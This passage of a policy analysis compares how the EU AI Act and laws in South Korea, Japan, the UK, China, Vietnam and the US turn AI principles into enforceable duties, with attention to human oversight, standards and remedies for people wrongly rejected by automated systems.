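For people, a stronger version of the ACM experiment would need about 400 professionals in each group to detect a shift of ten percentage points reliably. It should include a group whose employer enforces the code, since the meta-analysis suggests that a code's effect depends on enforcement. Even this experiment wouldn't test Seger's view fairly, because a culture forms over years. Researchers would have to follow new employees at companies with and without an active code and compare what they object to and what happens when they object.

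The best evidence of whether principles guide companies would be decisions that cost them money. Google pledged in its 2018 principles not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in February 2025. This supports the critics, since nothing prevented the reversal. But the pledge was specific enough for outsiders to notice its removal and object, which they could hardly have done with a promise to be "socially beneficial". One case can't show how often principles hold under pressure. Researchers would need records of projects that companies refused, delayed or redesigned because of a principle, and companies rarely publish them.

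Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. The AI Act is partly such a framework, and it grew partly out of the expert group's guidelines. But it regulates products and how companies use them, and it doesn't require developers to put the interests of the people affected first.

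## How the European Union turned principles into law

The AI Act regulates products because its drafters built on EU product safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years after its expert group published the ethics guidelines, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. It is probably the most detailed attempt so far to turn AI principles into enforceable duties.

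### What an enforceable duty needs

To make a principle enforceable, a law has to specify who must comply, exactly what they must do and how compliance will be tested. For example, a welfare agency might want software to decide applications for help with heating bills. A law applying the principle that people should be able to oversee AI could place the duty on the software's supplier, the agency or both. It could require that staff be able to overrule any refusal, and test this with a trial in which they try to do so. Whoever holds the duty must keep evidence of the results, and a supervisory authority must have the power to demand it. The penalty should make breaking the rule cost more than following it, and anyone harmed by a breach should have a remedy.

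A legal duty can fail if it lacks a test or a remedy. Without a test, the supplier and the supervisor can argue indefinitely about what counts as oversight. The state may collect a fine, but if the law gives no remedy to an applicant whom the software wrongly refused, she still can't heat her home.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act's requirements depend mainly on a system's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits.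 Chatbots and systems that generate images or text are subject to transparency rules, while most other AI, such as spam filters, is subject to almost no requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. A public authority can fill both roles. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, a welfare agency that developed the heating software for its own use would be both provider and deployer.

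### What happened to the seven requirements

The expert group wanted all AI systems to meet its seven requirements, but most of the corresponding articles in the Act apply only to high-risk systems. The Act also covers some requirements much better than others.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main provisions in the Act | What shrank or disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, design for oversight; Article 26, trained overseers; Article 5, ban on harmful manipulation | The wider aim of empowering people to make informed decisions |
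| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9, risk management; Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little, for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, quality of data | Privacy, which the Act leaves mostly to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13, documentation, logs and instructions; Article 50, disclosure and marking | Openness about business models |
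| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, bias in data; Article 16, accessibility | Involving affected people in design, which became voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95, voluntary codes of conduct; Annex XI, energy records for general-purpose models | Nearly all binding duties |
| Accountability | Article 17, quality management; Article 43, conformity assessment; Article 73, incident reports; Article 85, complaints | Redress, apart from complaints and explanations |

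Of the seven requirements, societal and environmental well-being was weakened the most in the move from principles to law. The European Commission group had wanted AI to benefit everyone, including future generations, and to take other living beings into account. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for an article that would have required everyone who supplies or uses AI to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, including social and environmental well-being. Negotiators dropped that article, and the seven requirements now appear together only in the Act's preamble, which creates no duties.

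The binding text still addresses the environment in a few places. Environmental protection is among the Act's stated purposes, and providers of high-risk systems will have to report incidents that seriously harm the environment. Article 40 requires the European Commission to request standards on AI's use of energy and other resources, but the ten areas of requested standards listed in the Commission's *General FAQ* do not include energy.

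The scope of product safety law probably explains this. That law deals with whether one product is safe for the people around it, and has no obvious place for harm that builds up over billions of uses or for a fair division of the gains. Difficulty of measurement can't be the explanation, because energy is the easiest part of stewardship to measure.

### Human oversight in Article 14

Much more of the human oversight principle made it into law. The 2019 guidelines described three forms of oversight. A person "in the loop" can intervene in each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system as it runs, and a person "in command" decides whether and when to use the system.

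Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to do five things:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
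- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- stop it safely.

The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the double check disproportionate. Because police and border forces are among the main users of these systems, the exception could remove much of the protection.

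Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The welfare agency would be unlikely to meet this requirement if one clerk had to approve 200 refusals an hour.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system, but only that they be aware of automation bias. A supplier might try to meet the second requirement with an on-screen warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require mere awareness instead of regulating the bias itself. They also think that a duty aimed at providers doesn't adequately address causes in the context of use. In the agency's case, the supplier doesn't control how many files the clerk gets.

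### Whether overseers catch errors

Experiments give good reason to doubt that a person who can override a system will do so when it matters. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that occasionally failed to report an event. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% of the same events for students without it, although both groups had accurate instruments.

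Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but experts still often do. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when it was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Participants in the hiring experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues also often followed severely biased recommendations.

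A case from Pennsylvania is more encouraging. Staff on a child-abuse hotline used software that scored the risk to each child, and a fault made it display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. Overseers probably do better when they have their own information, which the clerk who sees only the software's refusal lacks.

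In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and then blame front-line staff. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

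Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before a democratic body approves it. The AI Act requires less. A public deployer has to describe its oversight arrangements in its rights assessment but doesn't have to show that they catch errors.

Overseers can also introduce errors. Suppose the heating software makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions but also reverses 1% of the 9,900 right ones. That removes 50 errors and adds 99, so the total rises from 100 to 149. A regulator judging whether oversight works therefore needs to know how often reviewers correct wrong decisions and how often they reverse right ones.

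### The draft standard on oversight

Article 14 doesn't define effective oversight, but a European standard could. The latest draft on the subject is *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition of prEN 18229-3 from the German standards body DIN. The draft divides oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It also covers how quickly overseers must react, what to do when a person can't technically intervene in time, and how much risk a provider may leave for the deployer to handle with its own measures.

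The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, separate from the one on awareness. If that clause stays in the final text, an on-screen warning probably won't be enough. The supplier might have to plant known errors among real cases and count how many the staff catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that such testing will be complex, because nobody has settled when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough.

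#### How a standard gets legal effect

A harmonised standard starts when the Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write one. Experts nominated through national standards bodies draft it in a joint committee called JTC 21. National members comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. The Commission then checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

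From then on, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to an authority that disagrees. Providers can comply in some other way, but they then have to show that they meet the requirement.

#### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

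Part of the reason is that the committee couldn't simply adopt international standards. The Commission considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management standard, don't match those of the Act. The subject is also unusual for a standards committee, whose members have less experience in specifying an acceptable risk to a fundamental right than in specifying a physical limit, such as the maximum surface temperature of a kettle.

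Agreement was also hard to reach. The draft on quality management systems failed its public enquiry in January 2026, with too few national members in favour and too few votes when weighted by population. It attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that a revised version had become the first published standard in the series. Other sources give a later date. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* page records its adoption on 12 July and its entry into force on 14 October, and the European Parliament puts publication in October. The remaining standards were still in development in October.

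The standards bodies had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to develop the standards faster. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the second vote. If it did, the committee would leave any comments for the next version. A flaw that a trade union pointed out during the enquiry could therefore remain in the published standard.

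#### Who makes the value choices

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standardisation. They worried that private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would decide questions that legislators had avoided.

The drafts support them. According to ETUC, the draft on risk management sets out methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk", including risks to fundamental rights. Those methods bear directly on whether 500 wrongful refusals a year are too many. Companies also have more staff to send to committee meetings than charities do. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part at European level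 but cannot vote there.

DIN charges at least €105.20 for access to the roughly 30-page oversight draft. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to four harmonised standards on toys, because such standards form part of EU law. The ruling should help people read finished AI standards, but not comment on drafts.

The Commission has some answers to the objection. Its officials observe the committee's meetings, it can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't reflect the Act, and Article 41 allows it to write its own common specifications if suitable standards don't appear. These checks work better against a standard that contradicts the Act than on questions the Act leaves open, because the Commission can't easily reject an acceptable level of risk as wrong when the Act doesn't set one.

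### From self-assessment to a fine

Before selling the heating software, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, including public benefits, the supplier does the assessment itself, so no outsider has to examine the oversight measures before 200,000 people depend on them. The supplier checks its own documentation and quality management system, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

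Providers of remote identification and other biometric systems need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, unless they have applied harmonised standards in full. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body. Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than using a notified body, and the EU would struggle to find enough qualified assessors for every hiring tool and exam-marking system. But self-assessment makes later supervision much more important.

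National market surveillance authorities usually carry out that supervision. They can demand documentation, test a system and, if other means are insufficient, inspect its source code. They can also order a provider to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. Spain's national AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published guidance on human oversight for companies to use until harmonised standards are available.

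Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. Two competing hiring tools could have different supervisors if one company built its own language model and the other uses another company's. A national authority that suspects a breach in the AI Office's area can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

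The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. In 2026, the European Union extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies, except for banned practices. For a company with 500 staff and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for poor oversight fell from €15 million to €3 million.

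The welfare agency itself may face no fine, because each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

EU law on AI is weakest in the remedies it gives people who are harmed. Under the AI Act, an applicant wrongly refused benefits has no right to compensation and needs an ordinary benefits appeal to get her payment. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. New product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but mainly for physical or psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. Since July 2026, recognised consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions against businesses for breaches of the AI Act. These actions could help borrowers complaining about a bank, but probably not people complaining about a welfare agency.

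### The Digital Omnibus and the new timetable

The high-risk duties for listed uses should have applied from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the dates). The timetable is now as follows:

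| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; most rules on supervision and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and newly released generative systems; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of output from older generative systems |
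| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The four-month delay for older generative systems, until December 2026, applied only to marking their output. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that it didn't extend to other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

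The new ban distinguishes between the responsibilities of providers and users. It covers systems designed to make such images. It also covers general image generators if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system to make such images.

The largest exception covers systems already on sale. If a provider sells one copy of its hiring software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design or, for public authorities' systems, in August 2030 at the latest. Hiring software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption within a few years, but until then companies have an incentive to sell early and update little.

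The Act's main high-risk rules no longer cover AI in machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

### Enforcement so far

The European Parliament timeline gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the rules that already apply. It names no cases, but a guide to dates might not include them. Quick results are unlikely because the AI Office must share its preliminary findings with a company before ruling against it, and national authorities started work late, according to the recitals of the European Union regulation.

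In September 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under data protection law for building a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, a practice that the AI Act now also bans. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Regulators could have the same difficulty enforcing the AI Act against a foreign company with no assets in Europe.

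### Whether the delay was justified

The official reason for the delay, given in the same recitals, is that missing standards and the late setting up of authorities made compliance more expensive than expected. The supplier of the heating software would have had to guess what effective oversight means, pay lawyers to defend the guess and perhaps redesign the product when the standard came out. A large company can afford that more easily than a start-up. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* report on the May agreement gives the same reason, that standards and other support should be in place before the rules apply.

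The late standards are a good argument for some delay. But the Act never made its duties depend on standards, and companies had known the text since July 2024. The delay leaves job applicants and benefit claimants without the protection for another 16 months, though they did nothing to make the standards late. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties once support for compliance was ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. The final law fixes those dates as the start, which is fairer to the people affected because further delays to the standards can't postpone their protection again.

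Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, reports in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that some civil society groups see the Omnibus as a retreat from hard-won rights. Haynes thinks it "delivered for the business lobby" but also credits it with closing gaps. Some of the changes lend the critics some support. Employers used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. Equality bodies and other rights authorities now have to get a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. But the Omnibus also added a ban and gave the AI Office powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties.

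From the opposite side, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only gained time. The description of the changes as cosmetic is largely accurate for listed uses, where the supplier of the heating software will eventually have to meet nearly the same requirements as before. It is less accurate for machinery makers and for companies whose existing products may never have to comply.

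The two groups of critics disagree mainly about whether the high-risk requirements are worth their cost. Because of the postponement, the EU will have no evidence from enforcing them before 2028.

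## How other governments give principles force

Other governments have tried quicker or lighter ways to give AI principles legal effect. South Korea and Japan each passed one framework law, while the United Kingdom leaves AI to its existing regulators. China writes binding rules for particular services. In the United States, most new AI law comes from the states.

To compare these approaches, suppose a warehouse company buys software that scores CVs, and the software rejects a woman because of a two-year gap in her employment, which she spent looking after a baby. No recruiter reads her application. The rule about gaps probably excludes more women than men. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for such software won't apply until December 2027.

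### Framework laws in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines support for the AI industry with regulation. The act's duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. A company offering "high-impact" AI must tell users so in advance, plan for risks, arrange human supervision, prepare explanations and keep records for five years. Assessing an AI system's effect on fundamental rights is optional, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. The act's definition of high-impact AI includes "employment and loan assessments", according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown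 University.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Act is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000). The science ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users about its AI, but it can fine a company for failing to manage risk only if the company ignores a corrective order. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

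The grace period was due to end in January 2027. In December 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it because the detailed criteria were still unsettled (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). Companies do seem confused. By late September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency duties and 117 about what counts as high-impact AI (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

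The warehouse company may have no duties under the Act. The Act doesn't regulate users (those who receive an AI product or service), and a company that buys software for its own recruitment looks like a user. The supplier would then have to notify the company, but nobody would have to notify the applicant. Rhim, in *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, a guide from the employment law firm Littler, thinks the Act may still cover employers that use AI tools with a material effect on people's rights.

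Companies that build their own software face similar doubts. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) covers a November seminar where the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that a bank assessing loan applications with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so owes applicants no notice. Kang wanted lawmakers to rule this reading out. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher from the parliament's research service, criticised the Act for doing too little about redress and compensation. By contrast, *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, complained in October that companies face the same rules for AI they use only internally as for AI they offer to customers.

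APC (2025), a report from an international network of civil society groups, criticises the Act for weak penalties, for inadequate rights and remedies for people affected by AI, and for banning no uses of AI. The Act does state that these people should be able to get a meaningful explanation of an AI system's result, but only as a basic principle with no penalty attached. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, objects instead that the Act's blunt mandates threaten its industrial aims. A $20,000 fine can't do much damage to a large company, but uncertainty about who must comply can be expensive even if nobody is fined.

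The applicant's better options come from other Korean laws. Since 2024, privacy law has entitled people to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. She could also take a sex discrimination complaint to the Labour Relations Commission, which can order a remedy. Members of parliament are also trying to improve the AI Basic Act itself, and proposed nine amendments between late June and early August 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes one that would classify AI used to assign tasks and manage staff as high-impact.

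Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, requires less of companies. Those that use AI in their business must cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice, but the Act contains no fines. The Act relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with ministries and avoid bad publicity.

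The approach had an early test in January 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office asked the social network X to stop its Grok chatbot from making sexualised images of real people without their consent. X restricted the feature that month. But regulators with much stronger powers, including the UK's, were investigating X at the same time, so it's unclear whether Japan's request would have been enough on its own.

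Japan's AI law gives the warehouse applicant nothing she can use, and the country's equal opportunity law doesn't help much either. The equal opportunity law bans indirect sex discrimination only for a short list of criteria, such as height and willingness to relocate, and the list doesn't include gaps in employment.

### Existing regulators in the United Kingdom

In March 2023, the British government published five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked regulators to apply the principles using their existing powers, so the financial regulator deals with credit scoring and the medicines regulator with diagnostic software. The government did not give the principles legal force or create an AI regulator.

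Such a system can act quickly where a regulator already has strong powers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the suppliers accepted all of them at least in part. However, the suppliers had agreed to the audits, and a company with worse practices might have refused.

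Under British data protection law, as amended from February 2026, a warehouse company may let software reject job applicants on its own. But if the software rejects a woman, the company must tell her about the decision, let her challenge it and have a person intervene if she asks. She can also sue for indirect sex discrimination in an employment tribunal.

Such a case can take years and require outside money. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to his work in 2021 after failing the app's facial recognition checks. The equality regulator and a trade union funded his discrimination claim, and he received a settlement in March 2024. Because he settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the software was discriminatory. The warehouse applicant would also have to find out about the rule on gaps, which would be difficult because she would see only a rejection email.

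Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. It has now ruled out a separate AI law, arguing that one would probably just cut Britain off from the most advanced AI, according to 진 (2026), *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers would carry out threats to withhold products. The decision leaves the five principles without a statute of their own, so regulators can't use them to address harms that their existing powers don't cover.

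### Rules for particular services in China

Chinese regulators write short binding rules for one kind of service at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023, on generative AI in August 2023 and on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and pass a security assessment before they offer a generative model to the public. The labelling rules generally require a label that people can notice and a hidden marker in the file's metadata.

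China's generative AI rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, whereas the EU's rules on marking AI-generated content began to apply only in 2026. Chinese regulators could move fast partly because they didn't need a parliament's approval. The rules also combine aims that other countries keep separate. Providers must prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex and age, and their models' output must uphold "core socialist values". Officials use the same filing system to look for bias and political dissent.

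Most of these rules concern services for the public, so they barely cover the warehouse company's software. China's 2021 personal information law is more useful to the applicant. The company must assess the impact of automated decision-making before using it, and its decisions must be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on her, she can demand an explanation and reject a decision made by software alone. The maximum fine for serious breaches is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. As written, these provisions are stronger than any in South Korea's AI law. But China's courts and regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, so her rights may be harder to enforce against a state-owned employer.

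China may be moving towards a more general law. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The timing is uncertain, because the government listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025.

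### How Vietnam adapted outside models

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first general AI statute in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Much of its structure comes from the EU. It sorts systems into three levels of risk, distinguishes providers from deployers, and requires conformity assessments for some high-risk systems. The middle level, which resembles the EU's transparency rules, covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Like South Korea's law, the statute also promotes the industry, in this case through a national AI development fund.

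One of the compensation rules in Vietnam's law goes further than the EU's. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must normally compensate the injured person, and can then seek repayment from the supplier. The EU considered making it easier to sue over AI but gave up. Vietnam therefore adapted the European model, although it also copied some of the difficulties. The law depends on technical standards and qualified assessors, which the EU has not produced on time despite having far more resources.

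Whether the warehouse company's software counts as high-risk depends on a list that the prime minister issues. If the software is high-risk, the applicant could claim compensation from the company without proving that anyone broke the AI law, but she would still have to show that the rejection caused her damage, which is hard when she might not have got the job anyway. Systems in use before March 2026 generally have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027.

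### State and federal law in the United States

#### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but that duty has since been removed, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Employers would also have had to set up risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

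That law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement that starts on 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to worries about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's postponement of its own rules as other signs of the same worries.

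The new law covers software that "materially influences" important decisions, including hiring, and applies to employers of any size. Employers must give notice that they use such software, which can be a prominent public notice (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If the software contributes to a rejection, the employer must give the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it. The employer has 30 days to do this, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*).

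She can also have factual errors corrected, but not scores or predictions. If the software had misread her CV and reported a gap that didn't exist, she could have that corrected. Since the gap is real, her only recourse under this law is the human review, and the reviewer might apply the same rule. The old law's duty to prevent discrimination would have given the company a reason to question the rule before rejecting anyone.

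Only the state attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, so individuals can't sue under it. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to fix a breach unless it was deliberate or repeated. In a lawsuit under Colorado's older discrimination law, the court divides liability between the software supplier and the employer according to fault, and the supplier is liable only if the employer used the software as intended.

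The details were still in dispute in late 2026. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could also delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

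#### California and New York

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but they cover only businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, and only software that makes decisions without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules don't apply to the software if a recruiter understands the score, reviews it with the other information and has the authority to change the result. No recruiter read the warehouse applicant's CV, so the company would be covered if it is large enough.

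California normally lets people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human, which is more than Colorado offers. But employers don't have to offer either option for software that only assesses ability to do the job, provided it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The company would probably rely on this exception, and the applicant could dispute whether a gap in employment measures ability. She could also sue under California's civil rights law. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that this law covers hiring software and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

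Laws on frontier models deal with much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Both laws make risk mitigation a legal duty, but they cover only catastrophic risks and so don't protect job applicants.

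#### Federal attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not an executive order, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override. The administration's own main measure, an accord with AI companies in September 2026, is voluntary.

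Companies that operate nationally can fairly complain that they must follow different rules in each state. The warehouse company might need one notice for Colorado and another for California. But if federal law overrode the state rules without replacing them, the applicant would lose the new rights.

#### Older law

Much of the American law that applies to AI predates it. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission used its long-standing powers against unfair business practices to reach a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The commission alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

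Job applicants are testing two other old laws. Derek Mobley sued the software supplier Workday for discrimination, saying that its software helped to reject him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 she let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. She had not yet decided whether the software discriminated. In January 2026, two applicants sued another supplier, Eightfold, under a 1970 law on credit reporting. They argue that its scores are "consumer reports", which would entitle applicants to see their reports and dispute errors. If they win, applicants across the country would get rights close to Colorado's without a new statute. But lawsuits like these help only after people have missed out on jobs.

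### What the rejected applicant can do

The table assumes that the company bought the software and that no person reviewed the rejection.

| Place | Who owes what | Who checks | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Supplier: notice to users, risk plan, human supervision. Company: possibly nothing under the AI law | Science ministry; fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Ask for an explanation under privacy law; take a sex discrimination complaint to the Labour Relations Commission |
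| Japan | Both: cooperation with government policy | Government can investigate and advise | Very little in this case |
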